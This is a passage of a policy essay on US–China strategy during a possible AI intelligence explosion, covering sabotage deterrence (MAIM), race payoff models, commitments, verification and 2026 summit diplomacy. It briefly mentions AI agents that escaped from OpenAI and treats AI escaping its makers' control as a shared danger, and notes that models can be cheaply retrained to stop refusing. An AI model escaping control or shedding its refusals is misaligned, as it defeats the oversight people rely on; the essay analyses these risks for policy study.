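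They also have very different timelines in mind. Kreps expects full AGI in 15 to 30 years, and two decades of guessing about a rival would indeed be dangerous. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. If he is right, governments have little time to set up the transparency that Kreps wants. She admits that a state that opens up while its rival stays secretive may be at a disadvantage, and a close race makes that disadvantage worse. She also hopes AGI will help manage crises, but it can't do so before it exists. If takeoff lasts months, Brundage's worry seems better founded.

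Uncertainty can also discourage an attack. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who wrote the volume's last chapter, expect that a state with a temporary lead won't know how large the lead is or how long it will last, so the state will be less inclined to gamble on it. But Pruet and colleagues think a state is more likely to attack if it isn't sure it has time to respond to a rival's breakthrough.

These claims are compatible because a leader has reason to wait if she doubts her attack would work, but reason to hurry if she doubts she will get another chance. So a government that wants to avoid being attacked has to harden its data centres and also convince its rival that no sudden breakthrough is about to happen. An intelligence explosion would make convincing the rival much harder.

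Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. For now, AI research mostly looks like people writing software in large buildings. A visible intelligence explosion would not look harmless, and they compare it to the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States risked nuclear war rather than accept Soviet missiles nearby. But President Kennedy had photographs of the missiles and could demand that the Soviet Union remove them. A president who learned of an intelligence explosion from a spy's report might not know what to demand or how to check that the other side had complied.

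A leader who accepted Fearon's argument could watch the same intelligence explosion and respond by dispersing her missiles and sending more submarines to sea. One who rejected it would still face a rival whose nuclear weapons worked on the day she planned to attack. The risk of nuclear retaliation is a strong reason not to bomb a data centre, but a much weaker reason not to corrupt a training run or cut a power line. Mueller thinks some attacks are too small or too hard to trace for anyone to expect a nuclear response, though neither side knows exactly where that limit lies.

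## Threatening sabotage to deter a race

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), published in March 2025, proposed deterring bids for AI dominance by threatening attacks that are small or hard to trace, the kind nuclear weapons do least to deter. It called the idea mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. MAIM would work best in a takeoff that lasts a year or more, because one that lasts a few weeks would frighten rivals more but leave them too little time to act.

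### How MAIM is supposed to work

Hendrycks and colleagues start from the claim that any superpower would act to stop a rival from turning a lead in AI into permanent dominance. Other states would fear either that dominance or an AI that nobody controlled, and they have the means to stop the project. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that the best models need billions of dollars of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. They add that most AI companies have lax security and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

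A worried state would begin with espionage, to find out how far its rival had got. If it found the rival's progress threatening, it could use an insider or a hacker to quietly corrupt a training run and make the resulting model worse. It could then escalate to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, then to missile strikes on the data centres, and finally to a wider conflict. Each step is supposed to show the rival how worried the attacker is and give it a chance to stop before the next.

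Hendrycks and colleagues suggest several ways to keep sabotage from escalating. States would tell each other which AI projects they consider intolerable and how they might respond. They would build large data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill few people, and would avoid fortifying them, because a rival might take that as preparation for a rush to superintelligence. They could also let each other verify where AI chips are and use AI to help inspect data centres. The simplest version of this deterrence needs no treaty, and Hendrycks and Khoja hope it would last for some years, until states could set up an arrangement that is easier to verify.

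MAIM's name deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction, in which a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack. A state practising MAIM instead attacks first, to stop a rival's project. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference and compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison supports their case less than they suggest, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while China has hundreds.

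Hendrycks and colleagues deny that they are calling for attacks, and think MAIM already describes the situation AI powers are in. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, complain that the proposal blurs a prediction with a recommendation. The difference matters because a state could agree that its rivals will try to sabotage its data centres and still conclude that it should defend them as well as it can. One defender of the proposal replied under the essay that AI is vulnerable to sabotage today, and that the recommendation is to preserve this vulnerability as the technology changes.

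### Seeing a breakthrough in time

The threat of sabotage can restrain a rival only if states can see each other's progress and know what would provoke an attack. They must also be able to do enough damage, and the rival must believe they would attack.

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that states would see enough of a rival's AI work to know when to sabotage it. A country might hide its data centres or spread the work over many ordinary ones, and even if a project were in plain sight, rivals might not be able to tell how dangerous its models are. METR needed private data from Anthropic to estimate how much AI was speeding up research there, and a foreign intelligence agency would have to steal the equivalent. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies already spy on rival technology. They are probably right that spies would learn a good deal, perhaps enough for a president to approve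 a covert cyberattack, but she should want much better evidence before bombing a building.

Hendrycks and Khoja name a threshold for action, an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge fleet of AI systems engineers the next generation with no humans involved. But a company can approach this gradually. If AI does 60% of its research in spring, 75% in autumn and 90% a year later, a rival has no obvious day on which to object. The company could also keep a few humans to approve the AI's decisions and truthfully say that its research was not fully autonomous. IAPS adds that reaching some threshold a week early wouldn't make the United States supreme, because supremacy depends on the gap in capabilities.

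In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a vague threat can still deter. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never specified how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. But everyone would know if the grid failed, so that threat is vague only about how much damage would trigger a response. With AI research, rivals might also disagree about whether anything had happened at all.

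A rapid takeoff makes deterrence by sabotage harder. Suppose, with invented numbers, that spies need three months to notice a recursion, officials need two to decide on a response, and the attack takes one. If the recursion takes a year to produce superintelligence, the attack comes halfway through. If it takes four months, the rival finishes before officials have decided. Hendrycks and Khoja report an objection from the researcher David Abecassis that a recursion might take only days or weeks. They reply that most projections give months to years, which would leave "plenty of time to disrupt".

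That reply seems too confident for the short end of their own range. Hackers who already have access to the rival's network could attack within hours, but preparation does much less to shorten officials' argument over whether the evidence is real. States could instead agree on an earlier threshold, as Hendrycks and Khoja suggest. That would leave more time, but it would also cover more ordinary research and so produce more false alarms.

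Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND warned soon after MAIM was proposed that it could create "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr recalls in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that they expected each side to watch the other with near paranoia and misread what it saw. Hendrycks and Khoja attribute this danger to the race to superintelligence and say it would exist without MAIM. That is partly true, since a frightened government might attack even without a written doctrine, and a known escalation ladder would at least give it something to try before missiles. But a misreading does more harm when both sides have hackers ready and have announced that they would use them.

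### Doing enough damage

The three RAND analysts also argued that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja describe a small number of enormous, exposed data centres. Each description fits a different part of AI development. Companies train their largest models most easily on many closely connected chips, so an attacker might stop a training run by disabling one site. Copies of an automated researcher need much less contact with each other, so they could work in dozens of buildings and exchange code and results. An intelligence explosion might therefore present many more targets than the training run that started it.

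*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises the same issue as an open question and notes that dangerous capabilities would be easier to prevent if they required large training runs. It also asks whether a state could sabotage a rival repeatedly. The victim would presumably find the corrupted code or the disloyal employee, which would make the next attempt harder.

Better algorithms would also help the victim recover. In early 2025, algorithmic progress was cutting the computation needed for a given task to a third each year. At that rate, a country that lost half of its AI chips could do as much as before with the rest in less than eight months. If it lost nine-tenths of them, it would need about 25 months. If AI had made algorithmic research ten times faster, those 25 months would shrink to two and a half. That estimate is too optimistic, because losing the chips would also slow the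 research. Still, an attack that would cause a two-year delay in an ordinary race might cause a delay of only a few months during a takeoff.

The defender who replied to Wildeford and Delaney also counts theft as a kind of sabotage, because stealing a model narrows the gap between two states without destroying anything. Theft suits a government that fears domination, but it would be a bad choice for one that fears losing control of AI, because two countries would then be running the dangerous model.

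Iran's drone attacks on Amazon early on 1 March 2026, after a major American and Israeli assault on Iran, give some evidence of how vulnerable data centres are. Amazon confirmed that drones had "directly struck" two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and that another had landed near a third in Bahrain and damaged it, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the attacks forced all three offline and interrupted banking and payments. The attacks disrupted about 60 Amazon services, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*.

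Iran said it had meant to hit Amazon. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the Uptime Institute, which advises the data-centre industry, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a giant cloud company. Amazon divides its sites in the Emirates into three "availability zones" so that customers can keep working if one fails, but the drones knocked out two at once. Backups that protect against a fire or a flood may therefore do little against an enemy who can attack several sites together.

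The attacks show that drones can disable large data centres, partly by cutting off their power. They are much weaker evidence about MAIM. These sites served banks and delivery apps, and there is no sign that anyone was training a leading model in them. The American military runs an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude on Amazon's cloud but did not disclose whether the attacks affected it, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*. Iran was also already at war, so it didn't have to decide whether to start one over a data centre, and neither the Emirates nor Bahrain has nuclear weapons.

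### Whether anyone would believe the threat

A Chinese attack on an American data centre could provoke nuclear retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney point to the 2018 review of American nuclear policy, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might decide to risk American dominance rather than a nuclear war. If the Americans expect this, China's threat of sabotage won't deter them.

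Governments also regard training a model as normal business and bombing a data centre as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as officials grasp the stakes. They argue that a bid for total dominance is an act of aggression, so sabotage would be self-defence. Opinion may eventually shift as they expect, but leaders would first have to believe that a rival's research could end their country's independence, and in 2026 most showed little sign of believing this. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, treats the proposal as an example of hype about military AI. If opinion changed only after an explosion had begun, the threat would become believable too late to be of much use. The RAND analysts add that a state that reached superintelligence before an attack could probably prevent it.

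Covert sabotage avoids some of these problems because the victim may not know whom to punish. Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM doesn't depend on anyone tracing an attack, since the risk of losing a project deters states no matter who causes the loss. But if engineers think a training run failed because of a bug, the attack delays them without warning them. To warn them, the attacker has to let them know that the failure was deliberate, which gives up some of its cover.

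Even a believable threat of sabotage might not persuade a state to stop racing. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr observed that a state that gives up its AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme a rival destroys. Suppose winning the race is worth 100 to a state, and the resources it spends on racing are worth 10. If sabotage succeeds 80% of the time and does no other harm, racing is worth 10 on average (20 minus 10) and stopping is worth nothing, so the state races. The threat alone would deter it only if sabotage succeeded more than 90% of the time. If the rival also offered the state a deal worth 15 for stopping, a success rate above 75% would be enough to deter it.

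Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a determined state might race anyway. They say the threat would still be useful, because that state would have to spend money on defences and might choose less dangerous research methods. Continuing despite repeated warnings would also reveal its intentions. This is a decent argument for using sabotage to slow a rival, but calling that deterrence is harder to justify. A government whose warnings had all failed would have to give up or take a more violent step.

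The threat could come from the United States. Jacob Stokes, a former White House official who wrote CNAS's August 2026 report, recommends an exercise to test when and how Washington might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. At an online event, he said that agencies including the Pentagon and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures, which could include military strikes on Chinese data centres. His report also recommends finding a better way to track the resources going into AGI and the performance of leading models, and keeping AGI on the agenda of talks with Beijing.

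An exercise costs little and might reveal that there is no good military option. In the earlier threshold example, a strike on a nuclear power was never worthwhile, even if the attacker was certain of the danger. Chinese leaders could respond to a strike on their data centres by firing missiles at American ones, or at American bases in Asia, and neither government would know how far the other meant to escalate. Stokes also wants the government to prepare to steal from China. Theft carries much less risk of war, but it would help only after China had built something worth stealing.

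Preparing openly has another drawback. China's leaders mostly seem to doubt that takeoff is near. If they learned that the Pentagon was planning to bomb data centres to prevent it, they might conclude that the Americans had evidence that it was near.

### Protecting, threatening or reassuring

In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller, one of the three RAND critics, sorts the ways a defender can avert an attack on its AI development into three approaches: protect and preempt, threaten and respond, and reassure and reward.

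A state can protect its AI industry by shooting down attackers, hiding sites, hardening them, or keeping enough spare capacity to survive losses. It has to pay for most of this in advance, and an attacker can look for gaps in the defences. Protection also does little to discourage attacks that cost almost nothing. In the threshold example, covert sabotage cost 2, had a 20% chance of success and could prevent a loss of 45. Defences would have to cut that chance to about 4% before sabotage stopped being worthwhile to a leader who was certain of the danger. If sabotage cost only 0.2, the chance would have to fall to about 0.4%. Mueller includes striking the rival's weapons first under this approach, but that could start the war it was supposed to prevent.

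Threatening retaliation is often cheaper, especially for countries that already have large armed forces. The threat has to cover more than the attacker's AI industry, because a state that is losing the race might gladly sacrifice its own weaker industry to cripple the leader's. Such threats work best against large, obvious attacks. Stating exactly what would trigger a response makes the threat more credible, but it also shows the attacker how far it can safely go. Mueller notes that a state could make escalation seem more likely by putting its data centres near civilians. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend putting them far from civilians, to keep a limited strike from escalating.

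A state can also try to make peace look better to its rival, for example by sharing technology or being open about its projects. Mueller thinks this would be difficult between Washington and Beijing in the near term, because each side will notice whatever confirms its suspicions. But it may take less effort than it seems if China is content to be a fast follower. Leaders who planned to copy American AI would have little reason to destroy it, though they would have good reason to spy on American companies.

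A state can combine these approaches, but some measures work against each other. It can't make its data centres as safe as possible and also leave them vulnerable to reassure a rival, as MAIM requires. Openness about a project may calm suspicions but also help an attacker. Mueller therefore favours measures that do little harm to the other approaches, such as spare capacity and better ways to trace cyberattacks. He also recommends teams that play the attacker and search for weak points, since the most important ones may not be obvious.

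In April 2026, Frelinger and Mueller proposed a strategy built around resilience, which they called AGI Rideout. In nuclear planning, a country that can ride out an attack doesn't have to fire at the first warning. They also want the United States to develop ways to quickly counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. Their aim is to avoid disaster on any path to AGI and leave later leaders with as many choices as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it.

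Mazarr proposes a similar approach called "Resilient Equilibrium", which combines resilience with mutual promises not to attack AI projects, better intelligence, and enough investment to avoid falling far behind. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that neither country faces one decisive moment. If he is right, MAIM risks war over a danger that states could handle gradually. But he concedes that leaders who believed in a sudden breakthrough might still attack, and the promises would do little to calm them.

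In a rapid takeoff, making data centres harder to destroy won't reassure a rival that fears domination, and the rival might attack before the work is finished. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a secretive, heavily defended race would "invite panic". Opening a well-protected project to inspection would reduce the secrecy and might reassure a rival that mainly feared surprise, but a rival that already expected to be dominated would only see the threat more clearly.

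Still, resilience requires the least agreement about the future. Even an American government that thinks takeoff is decades away has reason to protect the data centres that banks and hospitals depend on, particularly after Iran's attacks, and one that expects takeoff next year has several more reasons. MAIM makes sense only to a government that takes superintelligence seriously and thinks its rivals do too. The practical obstacle to resilience is that private companies own most American data centres. Mueller expects them to resist measures that reduce their efficiency unless they are convinced of the need, and a company in a close race may be unwilling to wait for a second site or a protected power supply unless the government orders it to or pays.

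## Racing, slowing down and making agreements

A government that expects a rapid takeoff will want to race towards it if its leaders mostly fear that a rival will get there first. If they are more afraid that nobody will be able to control the result, they will want everyone to slow down, themselves included, and will worry most about whether the rival will do the same. A leader could therefore switch from one policy to the other even if her forecast stayed the same.

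### How fear of losing control changes the choice

Suppose two states each decide whether to race or hold back, where holding back means developing AI slowly enough to test and secure it. The table uses invented numbers to show how much one state values each outcome. Its rival values the outcomes in the same way.

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **The state holds back** | 3 | 0 |
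| **The state races** | 4 | 1 |

The state gains 1 by racing whatever the rival does, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. The rival reasons the same way, so both race and get 1 each, although both would have got 3 by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back doesn't help, because each state would break it even if it were sure the other would keep it.

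Suppose both governments come to fear that a state racing alone would quite likely lose control of its AI. Winning the race is then worth less, say 2 instead of 4. A state that expects its rival to hold back will also hold back, because 3 is more than 2. A state that expects its rival to race will still race, because 1 is more than 0. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into a problem of trust, in which each state holds back only if it expects the other to do so.

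How much a side must trust its rival to hold back depends on the payoff from racing alone. If t is the chance that the rival will hold back, holding back is worth 3t on average and racing is worth 2t + (1 − t), or 1 + t, so holding back is better when t is above one half. If racing alone were worth 2.5 instead of 2, t would have to be above two thirds, and if it were worth nothing, t would only have to be above one quarter.

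The race will end only if Washington and Beijing both fear that AI might escape its makers' control. If only one of them does, the other will still think that racing alone is worth 4 and will race, and the first will expect this and race too.

The table is too simple in at least one way. If racing can lead to a loss of control, mutual racing should be worth less than 1, and a state that held back while its rival raced would also suffer if the rival's AI escaped. Whether it makes sense to hold back alone depends on how much danger a second racer adds. A second racer might add a lot if close competition pushes the leader to skip tests, but very little if the leader would skip them anyway.

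### What the race models assume

In a 2025 RAND report, *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon work out when each version of the game applies. In their model, two identical countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risks. One of them is certain to build AGI. The country that builds it first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c, which represents dangers such as lost control, misuse or war.

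The result is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left side is what a country expects to gain by accelerating while its rival doesn't. For example, if A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2, accelerating raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 80%. That increase is worth 0.3 × (100 − 20), or 24. If c is below 24, both countries accelerate. If it is above 24, they can settle on either pace, and both prefer the slower one.

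Under these payoffs, a country should choose the slower pace if it thinks the chance that its rival will also do so is greater than 24/c. That threshold is 80% when c is 30 and 50% when c is 48.

A leader who comes to believe in a rapid takeoff will probably raise her estimates of both the prize and the danger. Suppose she used to put the gap between A and B at 80 and c at 10, which made accelerating the better choice whatever her rival did. If she now triples the gap to 240, accelerating is worth 72. If she also raises c to 100, she should hold back when she is more than 72% sure that her rival will too. If she raises c only to 50, she should still race.

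The gap between A and B also depends on how well the loser does. If the loser can catch up quickly, as China may be able to, B is close to A, so even a modest danger would justify going slowly.

The model's conclusion depends most on the assumption that c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Under this assumption, a country can't make itself safer by slowing down alone, so it always matches a rival that accelerates. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a second country racing might add to the danger. They also assume that both governments assess the benefits and risks identically, which simplifies the mathematics but doesn't describe the American and Chinese governments well.

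In another version, the countries choose again each round, with some chance that AGI arrives and ends the game. A country can then threaten to accelerate permanently if it catches the other accelerating. Cheating benefits a country only if AGI arrives before the threat takes effect. Ignoring profits from ordinary AI products before AGI, the threat deters cheating when c is greater than 24 times the chance that AGI arrives in a given round. With c at 10, two countries that would race if they chose only once can both hold back if they choose repeatedly, provided the chance of AGI arriving in a given round is below about 42%.

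Expecting AGI soon makes restraint more fragile, but a government can offset much of this by detecting cheating sooner. Suppose both governments think there is a 50% chance of AGI within a year, and each would need a year to notice that the other was cheating. The threat of a response would then fail to deter cheating, and both would race. If they could notice and respond within a month, the chance of AGI arriving in that time would be only about 6%, and the threat would work again.

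*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also published by RAND, is gloomier. In its model, the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating, but the dominant outcome is mutual sabotage. Root then adds AGI-derived "wonder weapons", repeated play, and the option of striking first, and each addition makes the situation less stable. Conditions for cooperation may appear only when the model includes dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse, AI with the wrong goals, and the spread of the technology.

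Repeated interaction helps the countries in one RAND model and hurts them in the other, so a long rivalry won't necessarily lead two governments to hold back. But in both models, restraint is stable only if the countries face a serious shared danger.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) grant the two main assumptions made by advocates of an American race to superintelligence, and argue that these assumptions make racing a mistake. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The second is that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with their own survival.

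If these assumptions are true, a rival has good reason to risk war to stop the project. Katzke and Futerman see only three reasons it might not. The rival might not realise what superintelligence could do, which contradicts the assumption that it is well informed. The project might stay secret, which is unlikely given its size. Or the rival might think it could win the race, which requires the race to be close enough that the United States might lose.

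A state that avoided war would next have to keep control of what it built. A superintelligence that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could presumably also defeat those of the state that owned it. Katzke and Futerman also argue that AI would give a state a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, because otherwise other states would keep up. They add that AI is hardest to control when its abilities grow that fast. Even if the state kept control, the few people in charge of the AI would have unprecedented power at home, so an American project to defend democracy might end democracy in the United States.

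Katzke and Futerman conclude that states would race only if they expected others to, as in the second version of the payoff table. This is a good reply to the argument that the United States should hurry because superintelligence would let its owner dominate the world. But it depends heavily on the assumption that states want security more than dominance. A government that wanted dominance for its own sake might still rate racing alone at 4 and accept the risk. In 2024 Amodei, who has since called for a slowdown, wrote of democracies using AI to gain "robust military superiority". Katzke and Futerman point out that China and Russia could take such language as a reason to fear for their security.

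They also say little about an advantage that is large but not decisive. If Fearon is right that nuclear weapons would still protect the loser of a race, the loser has less reason to start a war and the winner has less to gain, so racing would be less dangerous and less necessary. A government might then reasonably compete hard for markets and better weapons while avoiding the most reckless research. Katzke and Futerman agree that a country can keep a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence.

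### How a leading state could promise restraint

Losing a race would be less frightening if the winner could credibly promise not to exploit its lead. In the payoff table, such a promise raises the value of holding back while the rival races, say from 0 to 1.5. If racing alone is worth 2, a state then does better by holding back, whatever its rival does, so it no longer needs to trust the rival to hold back too.

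The difficulty is that a state that dominates the world can break its promises, which is known as the commitment problem. The measures Patell and Guest examine fall roughly into two groups: those that leave the state worse off if it breaks a promise, and those that make breaking it physically difficult.

The simplest commitment is a public promise. A US president who broke one to China would lose some reputation at home and abroad, but American voters might not mind, particularly if breaking it seemed to benefit them. Other countries can also do little to punish a state that no longer needs them.

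Congress could strengthen the promise by requiring its own consent for a first strike. But presidents have often avoided such limits by arguing that an operation was too small to count, as the Obama administration did over Libya in 2011. A new law modeled on a 2014 bill might not cover an attack by AI systems that lasted only a few hours, because the bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, or that the president expected to last that long. Congress could also tighten the rules on covert action, which now let a president inform only eight members in some circumstances.

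The US government could get American AI developers to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. This would take little effort, and rivals might see it as a small sign of good intentions. But developers can't yet make models follow such documents reliably, and a government that wanted to break the promise could train a model without the rule.

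Patell and Guest's more ambitious proposals would put something valuable at risk. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country over which it had little control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked another state, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The United States would then have to capture the chips and defeat its victim at the same time, which is harder than doing either alone.

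Another idea is to build weapons that can't start a war. A weapon that fires only after an enemy attack would have to recognise an attack, and both sides would have an incentive to fool it. A missile that shuts itself down when it enters a rival's airspace would only have to detect its location, which is much easier. A third proposal would automatically disable some of a country's own assets, such as the power supply of its military data centres, if that country struck first. Similarly, under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, if any party reported a serious violation, United Nations sanctions would return after a set period unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

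Governments are least likely to accept the measures that would most reassure a rival. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would agree to the more ambitious ones today, and they doubt that it necessarily should. Some less demanding measures could backfire. For example, if the Pentagon announced new rules for secret weapons invented by AI, a rival might conclude that such weapons were on the way.

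Still, a promise can work without being completely believable, because rivals aren't certain of the danger. In an earlier example, a state would attack if it saw more than a 22% chance of suffering from its rival's dominance. Suppose China's leaders think there is a 60% chance that AI can bring a decisive advantage, a 60% chance that the United States would be the one to get it, and an 80% chance that it would then threaten China's survival. These multiply to about 29%, so China attacks. If American promises cut the last figure from 80% to 60%, the product falls to just under 22%, and China waits. But if China's leaders were certain of the first two points, the promises would have to cut the last figure to 22%.

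A visible intelligence explosion would remove the doubts that make modest promises useful, so a government that wanted to rely on such promises would have to start early, while its rival still thought the danger might be imaginary. Patell and Guest add that a promise may not have to last for ever. If China expected to catch up in five years, it would only need to believe in American restraint for that long.

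### What verification would have to show

A state that is sure its rival will race does better by racing too, unless it can trust the winner not to exploit its lead. It therefore needs evidence of what the rival is doing. Patell and Guest explain that, to believe the United States could not use its AI against them, rivals would need to be confident that the powerful American systems they know about are unable or unwilling to help with an attack. They would also need to be confident that there are no powerful systems they don't know about.

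Inspectors would have trouble checking the systems they knew about, because a test shows only how a model behaved when it was tested. Anyone who has the model's weights can cheaply train it to stop refusing requests, so inspectors would also have to show that nobody had altered it since. Companies would want to hide how their models work so that competitors couldn't learn to build them. A harmless model might also help design a dangerous successor, or invent something for medicine or industry that an army could use without further help from AI.

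Hidden systems are even harder to check, because inspectors would first have to find the data centre. To rule out hidden systems, a rival might have to account for most of the large stocks of AI chips in the United States. The United States would presumably demand the same from China, and both governments dislike giving foreigners an inventory of their computers.

To verify an agreement to slow down, inspectors would have to know how much computing went into research and how much of that research AI was doing, but not whether a model would help to disarm China. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verification. They argue that a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and have few connections to the rest of the economy, and that verification has worked under these conditions in the past.

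That seems doubtful for the kind of AI that companies were building in 2026. A company can run the feedback loop on the same chips, and perhaps the same model, that it uses to serve customers. It could use a data centre to write software for banks in the morning and to run automated researchers in the afternoon. Katzke and Futerman's description fits a secret government project better than it fits a company that gradually uses its own AI for more of its research.

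Verification doesn't have to be perfect to hold an agreement together. In the original payoff table, a state that races alone gets 4. If inspectors have a chance d of catching a cheat early enough for the other state to catch up, and the cheat then gets 1 instead, cheating is worth 4 − 3d on average. That is less than the 3 a state gets for honesty if d is above one third. Inspectors could therefore miss most violations and still deter cheating, as long as they didn't often accuse honest states. If they caught half of all cheats but wrongly accused an honest state more than a quarter of the time, and each accusation set off a race, cheating would again have the higher average payoff.

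Whether a state discovers cheating early enough depends on how long the takeoff lasts. If it lasts several years, a state that discovers cheating after six months can speed up its own work and lose little. If it lasts six months, the same discovery comes too late, and d is close to zero however good the inspectors are. Governments that waited for proof of an intelligence explosion before they began to design inspections would probably also discover cheating too late.

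### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first visit to China by an American president in nine years. Beijing then confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI. According to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026), both were worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing AI. A government could worry about such misuse without expecting AI to improve itself.

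Xi's visit to Washington in September produced more detail. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes a White House fact sheet announcing a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. The fact sheet also announced a channel for the two governments to contact each other about incidents, but gave no date for it to open. InfoCom, a Greek technology outlet, noted that the governments had also not specified which incidents would count or what they would tell each other.

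The name of the dialogue is weak evidence of what either leader expects. Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, China's foreign ministry said that it "respects the US side's wording", which may only be politeness.

The channel could still be useful. If AI agents like those that escaped from OpenAI in July hacked a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing might take it for an American attack, and American officials could quickly call to explain that nobody in Washington had ordered it. The channel would also help during a sabotage campaign of the kind MAIM envisages, when each side would be unsure who was responsible for the damage. But a call would help only if Beijing believed it, and a government that had ordered an attack would also deny it.

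Trump did not offer to slow down. Before the summit he wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Afterwards he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He put the American lead at one to two years and said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

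Trump talks as if he thinks racing alone is worth 4 in the payoff table. He may expect superintelligence soon and want to own it, or he may see AI as an industry in which it is good to be ahead. His words fit either view but not a strong fear of losing control, because a leader with that fear would not find a two-year lead so comforting.

Xi said in Washington that AI must always remain under human control, and again when he met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to the state-run Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). He had used almost the same words in July. This suggests that loss of control is an established part of what Chinese leaders say about AI, but Xi hasn't offered to slow China's companies down, and a country that is behind has an obvious interest in asking the country ahead to be careful.

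Bessent had raised expectations for Shenzhen nine days earlier. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, and that the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings. He also warned against illusions about their differences. After the meeting, he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In Shenzhen, Trump called AI "almost completely good" and said he opposed any "globalist regulation" of it.

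Three days before that meeting, the US Commerce Department issued its rule on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies, and Beijing objected. The two presidents were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* quotes George Chen, a consultant, as saying that the two governments may prefer to build trust by starting with something easier than AI and chips, such as farm trade. That order is sensible if takeoff is a decade away, but if it is only a year or two away, they would be leaving the urgent subject until last.

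By early December, neither government had made a concession in these talks that it would have wanted to avoid if it thought takeoff was decades away. A telephone line, a dialogue and an unwritten promise about weapons require little sacrifice and make sense for ordinary AI. The talks are therefore weak evidence that either leader expects an intelligence explosion. They are also weak evidence that both leaders dismiss the idea, because two governments that took it seriously but distrusted each other would probably also begin with a telephone line.

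The exchange on testing might lead to further agreements, since the two countries could hardly verify a limit on dangerous models without an agreed way to measure the danger. But Bessent spoke of testing models before their release, and an intelligence explosion would begin with a model that a company was using for its own research and might never release.

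## What crisis exercises show, and whether leaders should be persuaded

No president has yet had to decide how to respond to a rival that seemed months away from AGI, so the closest evidence comes from exercises in which experts and former officials play the decision-makers. In one exercise, players who thought AGI would give the first country to reach it an advantage favoured aggressive responses, while players who worried more about safety favoured an understanding with China. Warning governments about an intelligence explosion could therefore help a leader prepare but also make her more likely to attack.

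### Two Moonshots

RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of these exercises. In its "Day After AGI" series, the players usually act as the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president in emergencies. Someone plays the national security adviser, staff present the options, and the players recommend one to the president.

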